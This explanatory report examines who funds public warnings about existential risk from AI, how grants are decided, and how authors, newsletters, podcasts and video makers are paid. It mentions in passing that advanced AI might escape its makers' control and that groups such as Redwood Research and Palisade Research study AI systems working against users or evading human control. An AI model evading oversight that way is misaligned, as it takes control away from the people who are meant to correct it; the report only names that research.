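# Who pays for public concern about existential risk from AI, and how the incentives shape the message

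## Who pays for public warnings about AI, and how much

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently prevents humanity from achieving most of its potential. People who worry about it usually fear either that someone could use AI to cause catastrophic harm, for example by designing a pathogen, or that a system more capable than its makers could pursue goals they never intended and escape their control. Researchers disagree widely about how likely either is. AI safety is the usual name for research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish it from AI ethics, which concentrates on bias, transparency and inequality, but note that the two fields share many concerns.

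Only part of AI safety addresses the public. The messengers, meaning the people and organisations that warn a general audience of existential risk, include both nonprofits and individuals. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 under another name, and with Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organises open letters. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, briefs lawmakers and buys advertising, and PauseAI stages protests. The Center for AI Safety, best known for a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies, has a separate advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Other messengers are independent authors, newsletter writers and video makers. Many of the donors behind the nonprofits came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement named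 in Oxford in 2011 that urges people to give where evidence and reasoning suggest each dollar will do the most good.

### The funders

No official register covers funding for public warnings about AI. The closest source is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grant platform, compiles from foundations' websites, job adverts and private messages. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the edition of 1 November 2026. They cover all AI safety funding, most of which does not pay for public warnings.

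| Funder | Whose money | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | large donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | a Swiss nonprofit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | several donors | 15 | 40 |
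| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | donors who use its platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | donations to the fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation | its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
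| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | no figure | 10 |
| Sum of the rows | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for 72% of the first column. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports, alongside global health and farm animal welfare. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the interest in AI began roughly ten years ago. He said the staff thought an enormous outcome was unlikely but that its potential size justified the attention, which other philanthropists found weird. Smith reports that Coefficient is on course to give about $2 billion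 across all causes in 2026.

The second major fortune, which is much smaller, belongs to Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. His published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which puts SFF closer to the messengers' demands than most other funders. Coefficient and SFF together supplied 78% of the money in the 2025 column. The two fortunes became harder to separate in 2026, when Moskovitz put $29 million into SFF's main round, almost as much as Tallinn's $34 million.

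Longview Philanthropy advises rich people on where to give. According to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview offers donors of more than $100,000 access to private funds whose reports go only to those donors, partly so that the funds can support confidential projects. This makes Longview's row, worth $60 million in 2025, one of the hardest to inspect. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays mainly for academic research. Macroscopic's interests within AI include misuse and the welfare of AI systems, and it also gives to animal welfare. The Long-Term Future Fund used to be a familiar source of small grants to individuals, at $5 million to $6 million a year. Its giving fell to $1.2 million in 2025, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it in August 2026.

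The OpenAI Foundation is the new funder that changes the second column most. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, runs the foundation's programme on "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026 the foundation announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, but by November it had not published a list of them. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that nearly all the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. That could change if staff and investors at Anthropic and OpenAI give away part of their shares.

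FLI is missing from the table, but it may matter more for public warnings than several of the funders listed there. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. Few advocacy groups have received a gift that large, and it freed FLI from having to please a foundation every year or two. FLI passes on only a little of its wealth in ordinary grants. Manifund counts eight for 2025, worth $7.08 million in total, the largest being $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a commercial database of grantmakers, also lists $162.6 million in 2025 to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for a Future of Life Foundation. Kindora is a second-hand source, and FLI's tax return would be needed to confirm the dates and purposes. Even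 if both figures are right, they describe an endowment moving between related bodies, and counting them as a year's spending on AI safety would inflate the total by a third.

### How firm the totals are

Manifund says that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money appears in more than one row. The double counting is small for 2025 but larger for 2026. In 2025, for instance, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund's platform, so that sum may be counted in both rows. In 2026, Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that lets several donors share a panel of evaluators, draws on money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and what remained of the Long-Term Future Fund. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers and has begun making grants, runs partly on a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient.

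A bigger problem is what the rows include. Coefficient's $409 million combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and some of that $85 million supports work that has little to do with AI. But Coefficient also leaves some grants out of its public database. It has put its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and training at $351 million, more than the database shows for its whole AI fund. SFF's row also includes grants outside AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted the fund's grantees by their work over the previous two years and put AI's share at about 86%. Excluding all of Coefficient's general fund lowers the 2025 total to about $480 million. Keeping that fund and adding FLI's grants and the visible gap in Coefficient's database raises the total to about $600 million.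 The sum of $566 million is a fair working figure, but it isn't precise to three digits.

The figure for 2026 is much less certain. Coefficient's $1 billion is an allocation for catastrophic risks of every kind, and its public database showed only about $287 million under the two relevant funds by mid-October. The database omits a $160 million grant to Resolution, a research organisation, and one of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, but these still leave roughly half the billion unaccounted for. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. The earlier edition of the bulletin put Longview's figure at about $350 million, by doubling six months' growth in a running total. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes combined. Astralis has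 spoken of "mobilising" $100 million in 2026 and of granting $100 million in 2027, so its figure may include money raised but not yet spent. Giving is still clearly rising steeply, probably to two or three times the 2025 level.

### How a grant gets decided

Funders award most of the money without an open competition. Coefficient's staff usually pick a problem, look for people who could work on it and approach them. Macroscopic accepts emails but does not answer most proposals, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety grants. People seeking money to warn the public about AI therefore benefit greatly from being known to a few dozen grantmakers.

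Applications do matter for smaller sums. Coefficient has an open call for "capacity-building", which covers training, events, career advice and media, and promises decisions within three months. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. BlueDot's application for up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes to fill in, and BlueDot responds in five days on average.

A third method is regranting, which happens mainly through Manifund. A donor gives a budget to a well-connected person, the regrantor, who can give it away within days on personal judgement. The sums are small, but they can determine which groups survive long enough to get funding from a large foundation. The standard example in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) is Timaeus, a research group that got its first $143,000 from four people in August 2023 and support from SFF in 2024 and 2025. Timaeus later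 merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million grant, which Manifund describes as Coefficient's largest ever in AI safety.

SFF's method is the most elaborate, and because it publishes the results it is also the easiest to follow. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) sets out how twelve outside evaluators, called recommenders, divided $34.33 million of Tallinn's money. The "S" stands for simulation. A round runs roughly like this:

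1. A group fills in one application, which also counts as a request for a fast "speculation grant". About 40 people hold budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for these. Under the rules for 2026, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains, winning one is what guarantees a place in the main round.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The recommenders then argue with one another and redraw their curves.
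3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which express how much Tallinn values letting each of them place another dollar.
4. Software combines the curves and simulates many ways of delegating the money. It also creates an artificial extra recommender whose curves are the average of everyone else's.
5. Tallinn makes final adjustments, and the fund publishes the amounts.

For example, suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to group A is worth 10 points and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $500,000. For group B, the curve starts at 6 points and reaches zero at $300,000. With $400,000 to place, the first $200,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than B's. The next dollar is then worth the same to either group, so they split the remaining $200,000 equally, and A ends with $300,000 and B with $100,000. The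 method favors a group that somebody rates very highly, even if others on the panel are unenthusiastic.

In 2025, the backing of at most three people, with Tallinn's consent, produced nearly all of SFF's $1.6 million recommendation for MIRI, one of the bluntest messengers in the field. SFF divides its recommenders into a main panel of six and two panels of three, one with an interest in fairness and one in freedom. The freedom panel recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, the main panel $46,000, and the fairness panel and the artificial average nothing. Two of the six people on the main panel, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, which may help to explain that panel's small figure. Most of the recommendation was a matching grant, a promise to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a limit, so MIRI had to raise money elsewhere to collect it.

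Some of those who warn the public about AI also help evaluate who should get funding. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was on the same freedom panel. The evaluators for Lightcone Commons include Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky, Soares and the blogger Scott Alexander. After complaints about its 2026 round, SFF's operating company also began to consult a panel of nine outside organisations on contested grants, without giving them a vote. It has named four, including the Center for AI Safety, and three of those four had received recommendations from SFF in 2025. Informed judges with no stake are hard to find in a small field, but the overlap means that a newcomer with an unfamiliar message may have to persuade established messengers before reaching a donor. Some money skips these steps. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes an Initiative Committee, set up in 2024, that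 makes grants on its own initiative with no application.

### The part that pays for reaching the public

For most of its history the field did not try to reach a mass audience. Campos and Schiff call it an elite-led project and contrast it with climate change and animal welfare, which advocates framed early on as social problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that over the past decade tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that the drive to recruit influencers and sponsor videos is recent. One sign of the older priorities is the $22.7 million that Epoch AI, a research institute, received from Coefficient in October 2026, according to its *Funders* page.

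The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its *Digital Media Accelerator* aims to help video makers and other online creators who can explain loss of control, misaligned goals or the power of big technology companies to their own audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the application form gives planned spending of $100,000 a month. By then FLI had backed 30 projects. At that rate, a full year costs $1.2 million, or 0.2% of the $566 million of 2025, and Epoch AI's one grant would fund the programme for almost 19 years.

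Spending beyond that programme is harder to trace, and tax filings are late and incomplete. US nonprofits report their income and spending on a public return, the Form 990, but with extensions a group whose year ends in December can file as late as the following November, so returns for 2025 are only now arriving. The form has a line for advertising but none for the hours an employee spends briefing senators or recording podcasts. Manifund's grant database, Trace, draws on these returns and on funders' own lists. *Announcing Trace*, the launch post of August 2026, counted $2.8 billion of AI safety grants going back to 2003, and the total has since passed $3.5 billion. But Manifund cautions that AI assigned most of the labels for cause areas and that they may be wrong, and a grant labelled "general support" doesn't show how much goes to public communication.

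ControlAI's spending on public outreach would be the most useful to know. The group reports that in 2025 a team of fewer than 15 people published 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them, and it calls its budget small for the scale of the problem. Its fundraising post *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human) gives enough detail for a rough estimate. ControlAI puts its current reach in the United States at about 200 million paid and unpaid views, and cites YouTube advertising prices of $3 to $23 per thousand views, with an average near $9. If it had paid those prices for every view, it would have spent between $0.6 million and $4.6 million, or $1.8 million at the average price. Some views were free, so the true figure could be lower. The post also mentions salaries of $100,000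 to $200,000 for public awareness staff under a much bigger budget, so $3 million is a generous upper estimate of salaries for a team of 15.

SFF recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2025, down from $1.62 million the year before. The 2025 figure is a minimum for the fund's total funding, some of which pays for lobbying. Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI, which relies heavily on volunteers, appears among SFF's 2025 recommendations. Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) records a $250,000 grant from FLI to help storytellers cover AI safety in mass media. FLI also gave $1 million to HITRECORD, the production company of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. MIRI works on research, policy and public outreach. It raised about $1.8 million from other donors at the end of 2025, enough to claim its full SFF match, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations,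 and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

These pieces give low and high estimates, in millions of dollars a year. The low column counts only money clearly spent on public communication, at the lowest plausible cost. The high column counts everything that ControlAI, MIRI and the Action Fund are known or likely to have received, as if they had spent it all on public communication. The last row of the high column is a guess.

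| Item | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLI's programme for creators | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| FLI's grants for storytelling and media | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| ControlAI | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 0 | 0.8 |
| MIRI, including the match | 0 | 3.4 |
| PauseAI, smaller groups, and media grants inside the big foundations' totals | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | about 2 | about 19 |
| Share of the 2025 total | 0.4% | 3.4% |

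The range mixes 2025 and 2026 figures. It leaves out election spending by political committees, as well as FLI's own communications staff and advertising, which FLI can pay for from the Buterin money without making a grant. The least certain figure is the guess in the last row. Coefficient invites applications for media projects, and if a tenth of its 2025 giving had gone to public communication, that would add up to $41 million and raise the share to about 10%. This is unlikely, because its published grants go mostly to research, training and policy institutes. A 10% share is also doubtful because it would be about $57 million, more than the $50 million a year that ControlAI says it would need for a real chance of success and is still far from having. The best estimate is a share in the low single digits.

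Research and outreach spending still overlap. Palisade Research, for which SFF recommended $1.1 million in 2025, studies how AI systems evade human control, so its funding would be counted as research. But its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, has also appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a viral video on superhuman AI, and he features in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026. At a Berkeley event for creators, described in an Inquirer report that month, Ladish and other speakers discussed how to find video ideas in research papers, including those by AI companies. Research grants therefore pay for material used in public warnings, and sometimes for the spokesman, without being counted as outreach spending.

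Growth in outreach will depend on the same kind of donor. ControlAI invites individual gifts only of $100,000 or more and is not set up to take smaller ones. It wants every American adult to hear its message. With a budget of $50 million a year, it would spend $16 million on advertising, which it expects to buy around 2 billion views in the United States, ten times its present reach. That budget would be under 3% of what Manifund expects the whole field to receive in 2026.

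## How authors, speakers, newsletters and video makers are paid

What a messenger gains by sounding more or less alarmed depends on how they are paid, which is hard to tell from the field's total funding. Sponsors want an audience worth advertising to and may have no opinion about extinction, while a donor who fears extinction may happily pay for a show that few people watch.

### Authors

A publisher normally pays an author an advance, then royalties on each copy once sales have covered the advance. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and Soares and Yudkowsky could have earned well from it on those terms. But they state in *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?* that the whole advance went into publicity for the book and that the royalties go to MIRI to repay it for its staff's work. The contract lets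 them share in the profits only after the book has substantially repaid MIRI, and they wrote that they did not expect to make any money in the average case.

In a December 2025 appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) wrote that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had brought in. The book had been the main work of MIRI's communications team, which had about seven full-time employees, including both authors. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* shows $377,593 from book sales and royalties in 2025, when the book was published, up from $6,272 the year before. The 2025 figure, which may include part of the advance, is about 5% of the $7.1 million MIRI expected to spend that year.

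Royalties therefore give Yudkowsky and Soares little reason to exaggerate. Their salaries may give them more reason, because both are paid by MIRI, which depends on donations from people who already consider the subject important. Both men acknowledge that the book might bring in more of those donations.

MIRI's fundraiser of December 2025, its first in six years, came about three months after the book was published and gives a rough test of the book's effect on donations. MIRI sought $6 million and raised $3.4 million, with both figures including a $1.6 million match from SFF. According to MIRI, about 350 people gave, of whom 195 were new donors. The new donors gave 38% of the $1.8 million in direct gifts, or roughly $685,000. The book surely did not attract all of them, but if it had, it would have earned MIRI nearly twice as much in new donations in one month as it did in sales that year.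 It may also have persuaded some of the 155 returning donors to give again.

The match doubled each dollar given to MIRI by the end of December, up to a limit. Donors had given $514,853 by Christmas Eve. They gave another $1.29 million in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on 31 December, which is also the last day for a gift to count towards a US donor's taxes for the year. MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough to claim the full match.

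In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. These gifts brought the total, including the fundraiser, to $16.3 million. The 350 or so donors supplied 11% of it, and SFF, Moskovitz and the anonymous donor supplied the rest. MIRI depends much more on the good opinion of a few very rich people than on the size of its public following. The book may have helped to form that opinion, but MIRI does not connect either gift to the book in its account.

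MIRI's older tax returns point the same way. They also suggest that the price of cryptocurrency has mattered more to its income than how loudly it sounds the alarm. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in the news organisation's database of nonprofit filings, gives these figures in dollars:

| Year | Contributions to MIRI | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
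| 2021 | 25,771,321 | 166,490 | 129,916 |
| 2022 | 1,598,557 | 188,233 | 166,575 |
| 2023 | 1,200,992 | 573,477 | 206,615 |
| 2024 | 595,907 | 599,970 | 236,614 |

MIRI's 2021 contributions came during a cryptocurrency boom. Its *Transparency and Financials* lists Vitalik Buterin among its largest donors, along with an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021. Contributions then fell for three years, while ChatGPT made AI daily news and Yudkowsky became one of the best-known people warning about it. MIRI had large reserves and was not running fundraisers, so the fall doesn't show that alarm puts donors off. But the low contributions are some evidence against the view that the warnings of 2023 were a way to raise money.

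MIRI also took a financial risk when it changed its work. Until about 2022 it mainly did technical research, then it turned to alerting the public and policymakers. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI admitted that it did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work. It planned to spend about $3.2 million of a budget of around $8 million on outreach in 2026, and was unsure whether it could add one or two people to its communications team or many more. Donors' response to the appeal therefore affected how much warning the public would hear, whether or not it affected the content.

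### Yudkowsky's pay

Yudkowsky's pay from MIRI tripled in 2023, and in 2024 it was slightly more than MIRI received in contributions. MIRI could afford this because it was drawing on its savings. Its *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, shows revenue of $1.5 million and spending of $6.5 million.

Critics have used the figure to argue that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot afford to change their minds, because donors would leave and both would lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was small. Defenders reply that both could earn as much elsewhere. Soares worked as a software engineer at Google and Microsoft before he joined MIRI, and AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than he makes. The filings slightly support the defenders. In 2021 MIRI paid $599,902 to Edward Kmett, a programmer with no public role in the warnings, so a salary of $600,000 was not a special reward for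 alarming people. MIRI's *Compensation Policy* also requires the board, which Yudkowsky chairs, to approve the pay of senior staff without the person concerned taking part, and to use data on comparable jobs.

Yudkowsky has said that he received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that had risen in value, and that it went to him personally and not through MIRI. He was correcting a story that a donor had paid for his MIRI salary so that he could afford to declare AI safe and close MIRI. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him savings after years of low pay, so that he would feel freer to speak his mind or change it. MIRI's filings confirm his salary but cannot confirm a private gift. If the gift was large, it answers much of the argument about his job, but he still has other stakes, such as a reputation he has built on one subject over more than twenty years.

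Soares and Yudkowsky offer their own history as evidence that they can change course. Yudkowsky founded MIRI to build superintelligence, took a year to realize that this would not automatically go well, and took a couple more to see how hard it would be to make it go well. He says he told his main financial backer about the first change of mind, although the backer had paid for a plan to build AI quickly. Doing so put his income at risk and counts in his favor. But both that change and his later move from research to warning the world were towards greater alarm, so neither shows whether he would announce that the danger had shrunk.

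### Speakers

Event organisers pay professional speakers a fee, and more famous speakers can charge more. A speaker who lives on these fees needs organisers to keep inviting him, and a company planning its annual conference may prefer someone who excites the staff to someone who thinks the company should stop what it is doing. Paid speaking could therefore lead speakers to soften their warnings as easily as to sharpen them.

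For MIRI, media appearances look more like promotion than a source of income. MIRI reports that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares have drawn millions of views, on shows including *The Ezra Klein Show* and Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. Its tax returns for 2023 and 2024 show no revenue from programme services, where a nonprofit would normally record lecture fees. Fees paid to either man personally would not appear there.

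MIRI once made money from events. According to ProPublica, it earned $282,134 from programme services in 2011, or 30% of its revenue. Most of that probably came from the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran in those years under its old name. Since 2013, MIRI has never earned more than about $30,000 a year from programme services.

Some video makers pay to be at events. Liron Shapira, host of the YouTube show and podcast *Doom Debates*, has sponsored the conferences LessOnline and Manifest, whose attendees tend to follow AI closely. He credits the promotion at Manifest with bringing him a series of prominent guests.

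### Newsletters and podcasts

Transformer covers the politics of advanced AI. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names Coefficient Giving as the publication's main funder and rules out advertising and sponsorship. The publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, is a nonprofit with several other funders. Under Transformer's rules, funders have no say in which stories it runs and do not see them in advance, and reporters must tell readers when a story involves a funder. Staff may not own shares in the companies they cover.

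Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) is an example of the disclosure rule in practice. The article, which covers political donations by the staff of AI companies, mentions that employees of Coefficient had also given to two of the candidates, and discloses at that point that Coefficient is Transformer's main donor.

These rules guard against interference in particular stories, but Coefficient still decides whether to keep funding a publication with Transformer's outlook. Transformer says openly that the chance of AI radically reshaping society within decades is large enough to take seriously, and that such AI could be dangerous on a large scale. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, worked at *The Economist* and was later head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism. A publication with this kind of income can lose readers for a while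 without losing money, and it doesn't need frightening headlines to sell advertising. Transformer aims to inform decision-makers, so a small audience is enough if it includes them. But if its editors decided that AI was an ordinary technology, they would probably have to look for another funder.

*Doom Debates* relies on donations from its viewers. Shapira reports in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* that they have given more than $200,000 since the show began in 2024, and that YouTube advertising adds about $5,000 a year. Most of the donated money came from three viewers, who gave $150,000, $20,000 and $15,000. Another 18 people gave between $1,000 and $5,000 each, and 49 gave $500 or less. The largest gift equals a year's production costs, of which $120,000 is the producer's salary.

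Advertising could not replace that donor any time soon. People watch about 20,000 hours of the show a month on YouTube, or 240,000 a year, so advertising earns it roughly two cents per hour watched. The audience would have to grow thirtyfold for advertising to cover $150,000 at that rate. Shapira estimates that the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, one of the most successful interview shows about AI, has about 25 times his audience, so ordinary YouTube advertising would leave him short even at that size.

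Shapira takes no income from the show and has promised to take none through 2027. When he launched an earlier appeal, he was making his living from an online relationship coaching service. He has no salary at stake if he changes his mind about AI, which counts against the idea that the warnings are a way to make money. In the earlier appeal, he offered anyone who gave $1,000 or more a place in a private online group with advance news of guests, a monthly strategy call and a part in steering the show. He also said he aimed to move the average person from abstract worry to urgent alarm. People who give on those terms presumably want more alarm, and he consults them about the show. But he can go only so far to please them, because a debate show needs guests who disagree with its host.

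*The Cognitive Revolution*, Nathan Labenz's podcast about AI, comes closest to an ordinary media business. Abramovitch asked Labenz about its finances for *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), a study he produced with Austin Chen of Manifund. Over two years the podcast had spent about $250,000 on production. Abramovitch valued Labenz's time at another $250,000 a year, which brings the total cost to $750,000, and put revenue from sponsors and YouTube at $500,000. On these rough figures, revenue covers production and leaves $125,000 a year to pay Labenz, without donations.

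Drew Spartz, who makes the YouTube channel AI Species, explained the prices in the discussion under the study *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* on the Effective Altruism Forum. YouTube's own advertising brings in about $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long video. Spartz made about $7 per thousand on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one. Sponsors, who pay to reach a particular kind of audience, usually pay five to ten times the advertising rate, so a long video with a million views might earn $30,000 to $70,000. Short clips earn between a tenth and a hundredth as much per view.

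Those prices encourage creators to make long videos for people with money to spend. In the same discussion, Abramovitch noted that Jane Street, a trading firm, pays millions to advertise to potential recruits on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* and a mathematics channel, although neither has an especially large audience. A podcast that depends on such sponsors has to hold the attention of engineers and investors for an hour or more. Frightening them might keep them listening or drive them away, but the sponsor has no reason to care which.

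### Video makers

Most AI safety channels still lose money and depend on grants, so it matters how grantmakers judge them. Abramovitch hoped to give donors a figure for comparing channels, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares global health charities. He had an interest in the subject. He gives out money through Manifund, and Chen's introduction to Abramovitch's study mentions that videos on AI safety are among Manifund's most popular projects and that it might fund more of them. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

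quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing by the cost in dollars gives a channel's score. The first half of the formula is just the time that people spend watching, which Abramovitch took from creators where he could and otherwise estimated by assuming that viewers watch 33% of a video. The other half depends on judgement:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1, and influence, wealth or talent raises the figure.
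- Qf is the fidelity of the message, which combines how important it is with how well the video gets it across. The average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, counts as 1. If a donor would give up three minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores a third.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with the donor's own values, on a scale from −1 to 1.

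Abramovitch counted unpaid work as a cost, at the rate creators said their time was worth, and subtracted any revenue. The last column of the table comes from Michael Dickens, a commenter who reworked the study's data to count views instead of minutes.

| Channel | Cost in the study | What the cost covers | Views per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational Animations | $4,395,132 | grants received and spent | 5 |
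| Robert Miles | $1,000,000 | ten years at an assumed $100,000 | 7 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | production and a year of Spartz's time | 35 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 | one video, including staff time | 36 |

Rational Animations, which makes elaborate cartoons, spent more than all the other channels in the study combined. Coefficient Giving, its largest known backer, gave it $2.8 million. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and the figure covers the channel's first major video. Abramovitch found that AI Species and *The Cognitive Revolution*, which both earn money from their audiences, scored best, along with well-made videos 5 to 30 minutes long. He concluded that a good channel delivers about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

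Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes, and he gave the channel a Qa of 12. Qf is 1 by definition, and a donor who fully agrees with Miles would also set Qm at 1. Multiplying 31.6 million by 12 and dividing by $1 million gives a score of 379, compared with 31.6 without the Qa multiplier.

Nearly everything depends on that 12, and the evidence for it is thin. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and nearly all named Miles first. He met most of them at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a weekly social event, so they were the sort of people who already follow the subject. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is good evidence that Miles reaches future researchers, but it can't show that his average viewer is worth twelve ordinary people.

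The weights also exaggerate the videos' advantage over advertising. Abramovitch compared his 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar with about 8 minutes for promoting a video on YouTube and 10 for paying people a world-average wage to watch, neither of which is adjusted for quality. Without the adjustment, Miles gets 31.6 minutes per dollar. That is three or four times as many as the alternatives, while the adjusted figures imply a difference of twentyfold or more.

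Miles disputed both estimates behind his score. He put his total grants at about $300,000, a number he got from an AI research tool, and his channel's viewing time at 46.4 million minutes. He also wanted credit for his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel, which he estimated added 97.3 million minutes. Those figures would raise his score from 379 to about 5,700. Chen replied that the $1 million cost estimate allowed for the income Miles had given up to make videos. If the cost stays at $1 million and only his own channel's viewing time changes, the score is 557. A donor using the formula could therefore defend a score of either 379 or about 5,700 without changing any judgement about quality.

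Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips from interviews about AI on TikTok, had a similar complaint. The study gave his clips a score of 18, and he argued that it should be 389. He said Abramovitch had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of ten and had counted $24,000 of work, when he had done only four weeks on his grant, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch answered that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, which made the cost $26,000, and that free work counts as a cost for everyone, since otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. Trazzi did not dispute that figure and supplied a viewing time of 4.15 million minutes, or 160 minutes per dollar.

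The answer still depends on the quality weights, without which it would seem to lie somewhere between the two numbers. Trazzi described the 18 as quality-adjusted in one comment and as plain viewer-minutes in another. The 160 is clearly unadjusted. Abramovitch had given the TikTok clips an overall quality of 0.1, which would reduce 160 to 16, close to where the dispute began. Trazzi rated them at about 1, which leaves the score at about 160. He had halved his first estimate after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take much in. The two men's scores could therefore differ by a factor of ten even if they agreed on every measurable fact.

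Other critics doubted that minutes were the right thing to count. Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less to a viewer than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, six times the next best, and *Doom Debates* came last with 1. Shapira replied that most of his show's value lies in the chance that it will grow very large, and that Nvidia would also have looked like a bad investment if judged by its early results. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would claim it. That is reasonable, but it favors established channels over new ones.

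Trazzi took a different approach in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), arguing that donors who want people to act should count actions. His example was a video that Siliconversations, a small channel, made solely to get viewers to email their representatives. It produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%, and did better than a collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations that had about 18 times the views. Trazzi would multiply views by the rate of successful appeals, and also weight for originality and for filling a gap. A donor who adopted this approach would encourage videos that press one demand hard and would have less reason to fund patient explanations that might lead someone to change careers years later, a problem Trazzi acknowledged.

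Prizes are another way to pay for videos. *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd about superintelligence, won the $20,000 top prize in an FLI contest and has had about 500,000 views. The creator of a film like this pays to make it and may win nothing, because the money goes to whoever pleases the judges.

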